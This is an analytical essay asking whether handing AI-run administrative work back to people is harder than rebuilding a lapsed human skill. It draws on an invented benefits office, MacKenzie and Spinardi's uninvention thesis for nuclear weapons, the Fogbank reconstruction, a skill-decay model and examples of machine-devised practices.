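# Handing AI-run work back to people when the AI devised its own way of doing it

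## The question, the terms and the argument in outline

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), handing back means returning a job from an AI system to people who can run it and answer for it. A special difficulty arises if the system has done the job for years using procedures that it worked out itself and nobody wrote down. People who revive a lapsed human skill are rebuilding something that people once knew how to do, but nobody ever knew the AI system's procedures. The question is whether this makes handing the job back harder than reviving a lapsed skill.

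In an invented example, a public office decides claims for a disability allowance. For decades its officers followed a manual that set out the conditions of entitlement, the documents to ask for and the deadlines. They knew from experience which employers' letters to follow up by telephone, when a gap in someone's work history meant nothing, and which claims to leave until Friday because the hospital report usually arrived by then. New officers learned this by sitting beside old ones. Then the office brought in an AI system. At first the system followed the manual, but it had targets for speed, cost and the share of decisions that survive an appeal, and its operators let it adjust its way of working to meet them. Some years on, it sorts claims into groups that match no heading in the manual. It takes them in an order no officer would have chosen, holding one claim until it has decided several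 others, and it checks some files repeatedly and others hardly at all. Payments go out on time and few applicants appeal. The officers have retired or found other work, and nobody has updated the manual.

Suppose that a court, or the office's own director, wants people to do the work again. The reason might be ordinary, such as a supplier going out of business or a run of bad decisions, like those in the Netherlands, where AI systems wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026). The office has the right to switch the system off and the physical means to do it, but that does little to help people take over the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access and still find it hard to intervene, because it has no workable alternative. On that account,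 what matters is whether people can reverse the delegation in practice, whatever formal right they have to withdraw it.

### Terms

The *function* is the job itself, in this case deciding claims, and it stays the same whoever or whatever does it. A *practice* is a particular way of doing a function, including its unwritten habits and judgments. The office has had one function and two practices, the officers' and the AI system's. Someone who complains that the office has forgotten how to decide claims could mean that the officers' practice has died out, that nobody understands the system's practice, or that no person could now perform the function by any means. Only the third would mean that the office cannot take its work back, and it could be false even if the first two were true.

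*Explicit knowledge* is knowledge that people can put into words, symbols or files and pass on in that form. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that nobody has fully written down, and that perhaps nobody could, so it passes mainly from person to person. Both definitions follow MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, whose chapter on nuclear weapons he wrote with Graham Spinardi. Their everyday example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone can explain, and which parents teach by showing the child and letting them fall off a few times. In the benefits office, the manual was explicit knowledge and the feel for a doubtful letter was tacit. Some of what the officers knew was unwritten only because nobody had asked, and a patient interviewer could have recorded it. Other parts might have been impossible to write down, which is why the definition says "perhaps".

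An AI system's practice sits largely in its *weights*, the numbers inside a trained AI model that determine what it does. Weights fit the two definitions awkwardly. The practice looks explicit because weights are symbols in a file, and a technician can copy the file to a second machine, which will then decide claims in the same way as the first. But an officer who receives the file learns nothing from it about how to decide a claim. Unlike craft knowledge, which dies out with its last holder, the practice lasts as long as somebody keeps the file and a machine to run it on, but the office's staff cannot use it in that form.

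The system probably leaves other traces too, such as a log of every claim and decision. Such a log records what the system did but may reveal little about how it did it. For this argument, a record is *adequate* if a competent person could learn from it how to do the work to the required standard.

*Handing back* has two conditions, that people can run the function and that they can answer for it. An office that hires staff to approve whatever the system recommends meets neither condition, and one whose staff decide claims by a formula they cannot defend before an appeal tribunal meets only the first. Chin and colleagues propose defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They separate whoever sets a goal from the system that carries it out, and they do not require people to have direct control over AI systems. An office that sets sensible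 goals and reaches them through an AI system nobody there understands could therefore count as being in control, though it would not have handed anything back. Their definition does help show why a director who regains the power to choose the office's goals, but has no staff able to reach them, has regained rather little.

### The comparison with lapsed programs

A *lapsed program* is an activity that people once carried out with skill and then stopped. The best-known argument about how much such a lapse destroys is MacKenzie and Spinardi's (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which would die out if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old. The weapons would then be partly uninvented, and anyone who later wanted them would have to reinvent them, because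 the surviving textbooks and drawings would not be enough to copy from.

They drew this *uninvention thesis* from the history of the bomb programs and from interviews with designers, and they called the sense in which it holds "important (though qualified)". For the benefits office, the thesis mainly sets a high bar for the claim that handing work back to people is even harder than rebuilding a lapsed program. MacKenzie writes that regaining tacit knowledge after it has died out is not necessarily easier than gaining it the first time. If that is right, rebuilding a lapsed program can already mean repeating a difficult task almost from the start. "Harder" here has to mean something like more time, more people and more mistakes before the work reaches an acceptable standard.

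### What writers on AI have claimed

Most of what these writers say about taking work back from AI systems concerns dependence and lost skill. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for national-security policy on advanced AI, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hold that "Each new gain in efficiency entrenches dependence on AI." They attribute this to competition. Firms that decline to rely on AI fall behind those that do, and once AI-managed operations set the pace, everyone needs more AI to keep up. Switching the AI off then becomes steadily more disruptive, as it would be for a power grid. This explains why an office might never want to take its work back, but not whether people could do the work if it did. Hendrycks and colleagues add that people lose the skills they would need to reassert command, but the uninvention thesis already covers skills that people once had and then lost.

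Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, discuss a case closer to that of the benefits office. They observe that bureaucracies work through human officials, who use discretion when they apply the law. If AI systems replace those officials, they suggest, the way the systems reach decisions might be "too complex for meaningful human review", and any review that did take place might rely on yet more AI. In a more extreme scenario, AI systems draft and interpret legislation until citizens cannot understand the rules that bind them without an AI system's help. One remedy they list is to require that AI systems or their outputs meet a high standard of human understandability.

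*Gradual Disempowerment* and *Superintelligence Strategy* present these scenarios as possibilities, and neither scenario is quite a claim about handing work back to people. An official who cannot review how a machine reached a decision may still be able to reach one in another way, much as a person who cannot follow a chess program's choice of move can still play chess. Neither paper singles out the case in which no person ever knew how to do the work the AI's way.

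Practical guidance can assume that there is somebody able to take the work back. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams made up of people and AI agents, requires that every delegation be "reassignable to human execution without friction or stigma". It also has the team keep a registry of what it has delegated, at what level of autonomy, for what reason and with what results. The benefits office could keep a complete registry for years without recording how the system decides a claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, tested transition procedures and retained human expertise. These are sensible, but the office cannot retain expertise in the system's way of sorting claims, because nobody has ever had it.

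### The argument as premises

The following argument is a reconstruction that combines the uninvention thesis with the worry about AI-run administration. It goes further than any of the works above.

1. The function now runs on a practice that the AI system worked out.
2. No person has ever held that practice, and no adequate record of it exists.
3. People cannot get the practice out of the system.
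4. Or, if they could get it out, they could not carry it out.
5. Handing the function back requires that practice, because nothing else that people can do would serve.

Therefore handing the function back is harder than rebuilding a lapsed program.

Premises 3 and 4 are alternatives, and the argument needs only one of them. If studying the weights, questioning the system and working beside it all fail to give anybody a usable method, nobody acquires the practice, whether or not a person could have performed it. Even if engineers recover the whole method, it may consist of weighing thousands of details of each claim against every other claim in the queue, which no officer could do before the applicant's rent is due. To reject this part of the argument, a critic therefore has to show both that people can extract the practice and that they can carry it out.

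Premise 1 can be false. If the system only applies the old manual faster than the officers did, it is carrying out a human practice, and the office faces an ordinary lapse of skill.

The contrast with a lapsed program depends on premise 2. People rebuilding a lapsed program know that people can do the work because people once did it. MacKenzie concedes a related point about weapons, that earlier programs give later ones useful information about how hard the task is. The AI system's record gives the office no comparable assurance, since it shows only that a machine can do the work in that way. But the office still has the practitioner, which the rebuilders may not, since weapons designers die. The AI system still runs, so the office can feed it as many made-up claims as it likes, changing one detail at a time, to see what alters the decision. The fact that no person has ever done the work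 this way therefore does not settle the comparison by itself, because much also depends on how much people can learn by examining the system.

Taken at full strength, the premises imply that handing the work back is impossible, because nobody can acquire the practice and nothing else will work. The stated conclusion is milder and more reasonable to defend, because each premise can be true to a degree. Engineers might recover only the part of the practice that deals with simple claims, or officers might be able to use the recovered method, but only at a tenth of the system's speed.

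Without premise 5 the conclusion fails, even if all the earlier premises are true. The office owes its applicants correct decisions within a reasonable time, whether or not it uses the AI system's practice to reach them. If officers with a revised manual could provide those decisions, the office could shut the system down, never learn how it sorted claims, and still have its function back. It would then be reviving the officers' old practice, or something close to it. That old practice is itself a lapsed program, so handing the work back would be a case of rebuilding a lapsed program and could hardly be harder than rebuilding one.

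A *fallback procedure* is a simpler method that people can use to perform the same function. The uninvention thesis has to allow for an equivalent. In their newspaper essay *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, so the world could lose the refined practice of weapons design and still have bombs.

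Whether a fallback procedure would "serve" depends on the standard that people have to meet. If they must match the AI system's speed and error rate, premise 5 is very nearly true by definition, because the system settled on its practice by doing well on those measures, and the argument is too easy to win to be very interesting. If the standard is what the law requires of a benefits office, premise 5 becomes a factual claim about caseloads, staff and rules, and it may well be false. It could also start out false and become true. The scenario of incomprehensible law in *Gradual Disempowerment* is relevant here, because a legislature that knows a machine will apply the rules may write rules that only a machine can apply. Other agencies may also come to rely on decisions arriving within the hour. The old manual would then describe how to do a job that the office no longer has, and officers who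 had kept all their former skills would still be unable to take the work back.

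## How people lose a skill and rebuild it

Handing work back from an AI system is harder than reviving a lapsed program only if the obstacles are greater than the damage a lapse does to human skill. The uninvention thesis is a theory of that damage. It starts from the premise that explicit knowledge, once people have copied it widely and stored it, survives almost anything short of social catastrophe. By the 1990s, half a century of publication had put much of the written knowledge behind nuclear weapons in the public domain, and no treaty could remove it.

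Tacit knowledge is more fragile, since it decays without practice and is lost when the last people who have it die. People who reinvent a skill may not be able to tell whether they have recovered the old one or made a new one. MacKenzie and Spinardi give the example of archaeologists who believe they have relearned how Paleolithic people shaped flint. Their tools may look right, but they can find out only so much about how those people struck the stone. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that the tacit knowledge behind nuclear weapons might vanish if design and production stopped for about two generations.

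This reasoning applies to weapons only if designing and making them requires tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi devote most of their work to showing that it does.

### The evidence from weapons programs

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, needed far more people than its founders expected. In May 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought the theoretical problems needed "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones". That autumn, the physicist John Manley's first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The founders had been largely right about the physics, which a lecturer could summarise for new recruits in five sessions in April 1943, but they had badly underestimated the work of making and testing the parts. That work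 drew in engineers, chemists and an entomologist who was good at handling very small samples.

The growth in staff is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it came from a decision to do a large refining job at Los Alamos that could have been done elsewhere. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that the physicists may simply have lacked explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy, which they could have looked up or hired specialists to provide. They think the historical record suggests otherwise, but the historians who compiled it were not studying tacit knowledge.

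They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. One interviewee said a new designer with the right background in physics took five years to become useful, and another put full training at about ten. One estimate put the number of good designers in the United States at about fifty in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Designers worked with computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, so much of what they knew was explicit. But they still relied on what they called judgment to decide which parts of a program's output to trust, and younger designers acquired it by working beside older ones. One designer had tried to put all of it into a classified textbook and failed because the subject was "too dynamic".

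The interviews also describe a small lapse during a voluntary pause in nuclear testing, which the United States began in 1958 and which lasted three years. Older staff recalled that people came to believe the computer predictions more and more, especially as some senior colleagues left. After the pause, a test showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how much ageing affected some weapons. Staff had grown more confident while their judgment was getting worse. The lapse is partly why MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that a ban on testing could erode the knowledge even if no country disarmed.

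Some of these witnesses were campaigning against a test ban, which gave them a motive to stress that they were indispensable. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the laboratories' computing specialists, who had the most reason to defend the programs, never claimed that the programs were enough. A harder objection to answer is that most of the interviewees had spent their careers on sophisticated weapons, in which small errors matter much more than they do in simpler designs.

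The last evidence comes from later national programs. If a full written description were enough, a country that had one should have needed much less time than the Americans did.

| Program | Start | First successful test | Help with design from an earlier program |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description and diagram, from a spy |
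| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known attempt to copy |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Some papers that Soviet advisers left behind |

The Soviet and British teams are the most informative, because both set out to copy an American design. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, asked for 70 people and had to explain why he wanted so many. He turned out to need many times that number. By his account, the stolen documents did not substantially reduce the experimental work, and his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had been at Los Alamos, but they had not taken part in everything the laboratory did, and they could not work out how to make the weapon just from knowing what it should look like. In 1944, planners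 expected a British atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952, the program had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them working on weapons.

A case inside the United States is harder to interpret. Livermore, the country's second weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents, but the two staffs got on badly. Livermore's first three tests all failed or fell far short. Because the laboratory had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos, these results don't clearly show how little documents can do. The foreign programs all seem to have succeeded at their first test, which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge counts against a strong version of their view.

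The dates in the table also depend on more than skill. Each country had to produce its own nuclear material as well as design a weapon, and their budgets and urgency differed. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to say how many years it takes to design a bomb.

They also consider the objection that people can now buy machines and software to do what once took a skilled person. Iraq's nuclear weapons program, which seems to have begun in the mid-1970s, came close to testing this. It searched the literature thoroughly and bought a good deal of advanced equipment and software, yet it had no weapon by 1991. An Israeli air raid in 1981 explains part of the delay, but the inspectors who dismantled the program after the Gulf War also found that it was short of skilled people, who still had to develop much of the technology themselves.

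What this adds up to, I think fairly modestly, is that written descriptions save capable and well-funded people less work than one would expect.

### Three reservations and a reply

One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's three reservations about their conclusion is that earlier success provides information even when no skill passes from one group to another. A child who sees her older sister ride a bicycle learns nothing about balance, but she learns that children can ride bicycles, so she is less likely to give up after falling off. Similarly, many people in France thought only a superpower could build an atomic bomb until the British test of 1952. Governments that started later also knew which approaches had worked and could fund just one, whereas the Americans had funded several at once.

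Another reservation is that related trades preserve some of the know-how. Civilian nuclear power and conventional military engineering employ people whose skills overlap with those of weapons designers, and would continue to do so if weapons design stopped. South Africa's cooperation with other countries on nuclear power raised the general competence of its engineers, though it did not directly aid its weapons program. People rebuilding a lapsed skill therefore seldom start from nothing, and they have less to reinvent when the surviving trades are closely related to it.

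The remaining reservation is that a simpler route may exist. Every well-documented program treated its first bomb as a step towards a more advanced arsenal, so the historical record gives little evidence of the minimum skill a crude device would take. Experts have disagreed about this. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, first argued that the barriers were low, but later put his name to an analysis that stressed the need for hands-on experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi do not settle the question.

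In a 2007 reply, Benjamin Sims questioned the idea that the skill is lost. He argued that this kind of knowledge is spread over many specialist groups and changes over time, whereas the uninvention thesis says it vanishes. Much of MacKenzie and Spinardi's own material supports him. Their interviewees said that a whole laboratory exercised judgment through layers of review, and they credited production workers with filling gaps in the specifications that designers had not noticed. The practice was also changing while everyone was still at work, because suppliers closed, materials became unavailable and new safety rules ruled out old methods. If Sims is right, there was never one fixed skill that a break in practice could destroy, and when one group leaves, others remain who know what it used to deliver.

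Sims's point is a reason to think sudden, total loss is less likely, but a partial loss can still do harm. If knowledge is spread over many groups, each group depends on work by the others that it may not know about, so a gap can go undetected until somebody tries to make the product again.

### Fogbank

The programs in the table were all acquiring a skill for the first time, so they are only indirect evidence about how people rebuild one they have lost. A more direct case is Fogbank, a classified material that the United States needed to refurbish the W76 warhead. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's warheads, decided to start making it again. By then most of the people who had worked on the original process were no longer available, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a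 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal. Staff reconstructed the process from historical records, and the agency had to build a new facility.

In March 2007 the engineers had a tentative process, but the Fogbank it produced showed problems in the final tests. NNSA made Fogbank a major priority that September, but the effort failed again. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, a workable method took another year. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that NNSA had spent $69 million on the production problems and that the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late.

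The reported cause is that the original process had depended on an impurity, according to Historic Mysteries, a popular website. The new plant cleaned the ingredients using processes that had not existed when the first makers developed Fogbank, and this removed the substance that produced the impurity. The first makers apparently did not know that the impurity mattered, so they had no reason to write it down. The website is a weak source for a technical claim, and this explanation is much less secure than GAO's figures for cost and delay. But it fits with *Curating the Stockpile*, in which the campaigning group Nuclear Watch New Mexico uses the line "It's the impurity, stupid!" to introduce the Los Alamos article *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*.

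If the finding is right, Fogbank goes beyond tacit knowledge as MacKenzie and Spinardi describe it. A cyclist who cannot explain how she balances still knows how to do it, but the makers of Fogbank got good results partly because of an impurity in their ingredients, and interviewing them would not have revealed this. People can evidently carry out a practice for years without anyone knowing everything that makes it work. The same website reports that once the new team understood the impurity, it could control the material's quality better than the first makers had. The team therefore ended up with a different practice that was easier to explain, rather than an exact recovery of the old one.

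Critics of the agency put more of the blame on its planning and management. NNSA had identified Fogbank as a high risk and made a plan to deal with it but, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, did not carry the plan out effectively. The Arms Control Association lists an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety procedures and poor oversight among the reasons for the delay. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads GAO's report as suggesting that bad planning and management did at least as much harm as the lack of a trained workforce. Both sides had a stake in the answer, because supporters of new warheads were using Fogbank to argue that refurbishing old ones would not work for ever.

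Bad management and lost knowledge can both be true explanations, but they explain different problems. Better managers would have started earlier and allowed for failure, so the warhead might have been on time, but the process rebuilt from the records would still have produced flawed material. The eight years between the decision to restart and a usable product is probably the more useful figure for comparison with AI-run work, although it includes the time spent constructing a building.

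### A model of slow recovery

A single case gives no general rate at which lost skill returns. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, propose one in the form of an equation for the skill of people who share their work with an AI system:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is human skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full mastery), and D is the share of the work that people delegate to the AI. The left-hand side is how fast skill changes. The first term on the right is learning, which is faster when people do more of the work themselves (1 − D), have more left to learn (1 − H), and already have more skill (H + ε). The constant α sets the speed of learning. ε, which Park and colleagues normally set at 0.01, stands for the ability to relearn from almost nothing through education or training. The last term is forgetting, which happens at a rate set by β and speeds up as people delegate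 more.

A second equation describes delegation, which rises when the AI is more capable than the people and when others are delegating too. Together the equations can produce a trap in which people with little skill hand over their work, get no practice, and so lose more skill. In the simulations this happens quite suddenly as the AI improves. When AI capability rises from 0.85 to 0.90, on the same scale from 0 to 1, average human skill drops from 0.594 to 0.162. Park and colleagues named the effect after a paradox in ecology, in which a richer food supply destabilises the balance between predators and prey.

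If somebody switches the AI off, D becomes zero, people do everything themselves, and the forgetting term disappears. The learning term is 0.01α at zero skill and about 0.25α at half skill, so people starting from nothing learn about 25 times more slowly than people who are halfway there. Park and colleagues conclude that the dependent state is practically irreversible, and that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

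The equation supports a weaker conclusion. Recovery starts slowly, but each small gain in skill speeds up the next. With D at zero, climbing from no skill to half takes about 4.6/α. Park and colleagues fitted α and β to national scores in school mathematics and obtained 0.013 and 0.004. With those values, the climb takes about 350 units of time, while skill takes about 170 units to fall from full to half under complete delegation. Recovery is therefore about two times slower than loss on this comparison, though they describe it as slower by orders of magnitude. Their own sensitivity test also suggests a weaker conclusion, since raising ε 25-fold, from 0.01 to 0.25, shortened recovery only from 77.8 units to 28.0. If people still took centuries to recover with the AI switched off, it would have to be because α was very low, and scores in school mathematics are a doubtful guide to how fast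 adults learn a trade.

Another problem is the assumption that learning depends on existing skill. This is reasonable for someone who practises alone, since a person who can already read a little gets more out of a book, but it fits much less well when there is a teacher. A new apprentice in the benefits office relies on the skill of the officer beside her and hardly at all on her own. Replacing H in the first bracket with the teacher's skill would represent this. With a fully skilled teacher, the climb from nothing to half skill then takes about 0.7/α, roughly a seventh of the time. H is also an average, so it doesn't show who has the skill. A value of 0.05 could mean that all the officers have forgotten nearly everything, or that one in twenty can still do the job perfectly and could teach the rest. The equation gives the same recovery time for both offices, but I expect the second to recover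 far sooner.

Once the last teacher has gone, the model becomes more plausible, but it then depends heavily on ε. If ε were zero, a group with no skill could never acquire any, so nobody could ever have learned anything for the first time. The staff of Los Alamos had never built a bomb, yet they produced one in a little over two years. They did have experience in neighbouring fields, which fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's point about related trades. Park and colleagues similarly recommend keeping ε above about 0.10 by maintaining training programs, documentation and apprenticeships.

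The evidence for the model mostly concerns forgetting. Park and colleagues cite a study in which experienced endoscopists, after twelve weeks of working with AI, found 21% fewer of the growths they were looking for when they worked without it. In another study, students who had used a chatbot freely scored 17% lower than others in exams without it. Park and colleagues chose a value of β for each field to match a single observation, and they acknowledge that the data therefore could not contradict the model. They also say that current evidence supports the rates of decay but not the sudden threshold, and that nobody has yet tested the prediction about recovery.

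The same caution applies to their results on preventing skill loss. In the simulations with an AI of capability 0.9, people who do a fifth of the work without the AI end up with a skill of 0.305 instead of 0.159. Park and colleagues correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but it is still less than a third of full skill.

### What a lapsed program leaves behind

Neither the weapons programs nor the model describes people starting from nothing. A lapsed program leaves things behind, and they fade at different speeds.

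- Veterans are the most valuable, because they can demonstrate the work, correct a beginner and notice when something looks wrong. They are also the first to go. They retire and die, and their skill declines before that if they are not using it. If a new weapons designer needs five years beside experienced colleagues to become useful, a program that restarts two years before its last veteran leaves has probably restarted too late. A retired benefits officer may be able to help for longer, but her knowledge of which employers' letters to doubt goes out of date as the employers change.

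- Records last much longer. The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made weapon parts from 1952 to 1989, and Coggeshall (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost Archive*, describes hundreds of boxes of its notebooks, procedures and drawings in a vault in Denver. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says that this documentation still helps its staff make better decisions. Paper keeps well, but the reader's ability to use it does not, because the original authors left out whatever their colleagues could take for granted. Nor can any archive contain what its authors never noticed, as Fogbank seems to show.

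- Products, such as a finished part or a file of decided claims, give rebuilders something to measure and compare with their own attempts. Physical products age, so an old sample gradually stops being a good example of what it was when new. Decided claims do not corrode, but a change in the law can make them poor models for new ones.

- Standards tell rebuilders whether they have succeeded. Final tests caught the defective Fogbank in 2007, when nobody yet knew how to make it properly, so a standard can outlive the skill it was meant to check. It fades when people stop applying it. Weapons laboratories that can no longer carry out full tests have to fall back on computer models and on the judgment of a shrinking number of people who remember the tests.

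- Proof that people can do the work fades most slowly, since it needs only a reliable memory that they once did. It does become less relevant if the job changes. That officers once decided 200 claims a week by hand is little comfort to an office that now receives 20,000.

After a long enough lapse, the people who had the skill are gone and the records turn out to be insufficient, so rebuilding the skill means reinventing it. The rebuilders are then in a similar position to people faced with a practice that an AI devised and no person has ever been able to carry out. Their clearest remaining advantage is proof that people can do the work. Such proof can matter a good deal. The Soviet government ran only a modest research effort on the atomic bomb until 1945, when the American bombs showed that one could be built, and then it made the work a top priority.

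## What counts as a practice no human ever held

An *AI-originated practice* differs from a skill that people once had and then lost, even if nobody who had the skill is still alive. A practice belongs in the category if it meets three conditions:

- Origin: an AI system worked the practice out and did not take it over from people.
- Performance: no person has ever been able to carry it out.
- Record: no adequate record of it exists.

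The performance condition concerns only the past. It leaves open whether officers could be taught the system's way of sorting claims, because a definition that ruled this out would assume part of what the argument has to prove. A practice can also meet one condition without meeting another. A textbook can fully describe how to sort a million files by comparing them two at a time, though no clerk has ever done it in a second. A system can also invent something that people learn the same afternoon.

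### Unwritten practices and shared ones

The record condition covers both practices that nobody has documented and practices that nobody could document. Suppose the benefits system holds back some claims because applicants from the same employer tend to send in missing payslips once a colleague has received a decision. An analyst who noticed this could add it to the manual in a sentence. If the system instead weighs thousands of weak signals, each of which changes the importance of the others, an accurate description might be almost as long as the weights. The office may not know which kind of practice it has. If an analyst tries to write the practice down and fails, that is only weak evidence that nobody could, since a better analyst might have succeeded.

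What counts as possible also depends on who has to read the result. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines a kind of opacity relative to the person responsible for a decision. A process is opaque in this sense if that person cannot survey its steps from input to output in time. The same process can therefore be opaque to a claims officer and clear to an engineer with a month to spare. Even a complete and accurate 40,000-page account of how the system decides claims would not be an adequate record for an officer with thirty claims on her desk.

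The performance condition is similarly ambiguous, because a group may hold a practice that no individual does. In the old benefits office, one officer could interpret hospital reports, another knew the local employers, and a third understood how the allowance affected other payments. None of them could have decided a difficult claim alone, but they could together. A practice should therefore meet the condition only if no individual or group could perform it. If forty officers could each carry out one part of the AI system's practice and combine the results, people could perform it, however inconvenient the arrangement.

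### Four hard cases

It can be hard to tell whether a language model devised a practice itself, because it learned from an enormous body of human writing. Suppose a model handles the office's claims and asks for payslips whenever an employer's letter gives suspiciously round figures. Nobody told it to do this, but people have long been suspicious of round figures, and the model probably picked up the habit from their writing. If so, the practice fails the origin condition, even if every officer who shared the habit has retired and only the model still follows it. The office would instead have a lapsed program that the model has preserved unusually well.

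In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) similarly distinguish "machine-native knowledge", meaning patterns no human could feasibly enumerate, from the know-how that AI systems extract from human perception and practice. Their examples of machine-native knowledge include predicting protein structures and detecting fraud. The distinction is less clear when a system combines human habits. If it mixes a tax inspector's rule of thumb with a nurse's and a loan officer's in proportions nobody has ever tried, no human has held the resulting practice, even though every rule in it came from people.

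A famous move in the board game Go is a less clear example of machine originality than it seems. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was a stone on the fifth line from the edge, farther in than players would normally go in that position. Professional commentators were startled, and some suspected a mistake. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand.

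Any beginner can put a stone on that point, though, and the game record shows exactly where it went, so the move itself fails the performance and record conditions. The way AlphaGo chose the move, by combining trained networks with a search through many possible continuations, might meet them. But even that method is partly human in origin, because AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from games against itself. Similarly, officers in the benefits office might be able to copy a surprising decision the next day, even if they could not have come up with it.

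Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit fits the definition much better, although the process behind it was simpler than an AI system running an office. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how he used artificial evolution to configure a real chip to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone. A computer tried settings for a block of 100 cells on the chip, scored how well each circuit separated the tones, kept the better settings and varied them slightly. Thompson imposed none of the usual design rules that make such a chip behave as digital logic.

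The resulting circuit was nearly perfect at the task and considerably smaller than a conventional design would have been, but its workings were bizarre. Some cells had no connection to the rest, yet fixing them in one state made the output less reliable. The same settings worked less well on another chip of the same type. The circuit was inactive during each pulse of the tone, but within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended, its output correctly reflected the pulse's length. Neither a software simulation nor a version built from separate components reproduced this. Thompson guessed that some stray electrical charge built up or drained away in the chip during the pulse, but he could not be sure.

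The settings describe the circuit completely, down to the last switch, yet another chip with the same settings doesn't do the job equally well. The process that produced the circuit, like the makers of Fogbank, had come to depend on a property of the material that nobody had specified. Later tests still showed how most of the circuit turned the mysterious signal into a steady output. They also showed that every pulse returned the logic to a known state, which made it very unlikely that the circuit would go wrong after working for a long time. People may therefore be able to find out whether a practice is reliable without finding out how to perform it.

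Routines in human organisations are the strongest evidence that the problem is not entirely new. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described a navigation team on a US Navy ship whose gyrocompass failed as the ship was entering harbour. The team had to correct its bearings by hand, and under pressure its members settled into an efficient way of dividing the arithmetic. Nobody had planned it, and the team was working that way before any of them noticed the pattern. Schliesser argues more broadly that government bureaucracies are themselves opaque, and that much of the skill of governing has long consisted of managing that opacity through auditors, specialists and courts.

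Such routines fail the origin and performance conditions, since people developed them and carried them out. The practical difference is that human routines have participants. In a comment on Schliesser's post, D. S. Battistoli points out that a ruler can send an auditor to find out afterwards why a bureaucracy did something, and claims that no auditor could do the same for a language model. That may be too pessimistic about future methods, as Schliesser suggests in his answer. Even so, a newcomer can join a navigation team, take over one person's share of the arithmetic and learn the rest by working there. An AI system's practice may include no job that is the right size for a person to take over.

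All three conditions are matters of degree, since a practice can be mostly human in origin and people can perform it badly or record only part of it. The category works better for parts of a practice than for whole systems. The benefits system might follow the manual on most claims, repeat habits from human writing on others, and use its own method only to choose the order in which it takes them. Staff could check by deciding a thousand old claims according to the manual. If 900 of their decisions matched the system's, its inventions could have changed at most 100 of those outcomes, although they might also explain much of its speed.

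### Where such a practice can sit

Whether people can access a practice that an AI devised depends partly on where it is: in the system's weights, in text the system writes for its own later use, or in habits that develop among several agents. An *agent* here is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, often using other software.

| Place | Can people read it? | Can people copy it? | Does it survive a change of model? |
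|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only in small part | Yes, exactly, if they have the file | No |
| An agent's notes and saved instructions | Yes, though parts may make sense only to the model | Yes | The text does, but it may work differently |
| Conventions among agents | Partly, by studying their exchanges | Only together with the agents and their memories | Not reliably |

#### Weights

Changing models replaces all the weights, and this happens often. *Model deprecations*, the AI developer Anthropic's list of models it is withdrawing, includes Claude Opus 4.1, a version dated 5 August 2025 that the company retired exactly a year later. OpenAI's corresponding list, *Deprecations*, shows a shutdown date of December 2026 for a version of GPT-5 dated August 2025.

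An office that had rented such models for several years would therefore have used several of them. Each new model may have worked out its own practice, in which case the office has already lost all but the latest and evidently managed without them. Or the practice may have passed from one model to the next through something outside the weights, such as saved instructions or a log of past decisions used as training material, and people could at least open those files. A single practice held in the weights is therefore most likely to last for many years in an office that keeps using its own copy of a model.

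#### Notes and saved instructions

Many agents can save text that they or their successors read before the next task. People can at least open this text, as they can software that an AI system writes for its own use. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave language models a memory that they could update after each problem, without changing their weights. One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 10% of these puzzles at first. After it found a solution in Python, saved it and reused it, its success rate rose to 99%.

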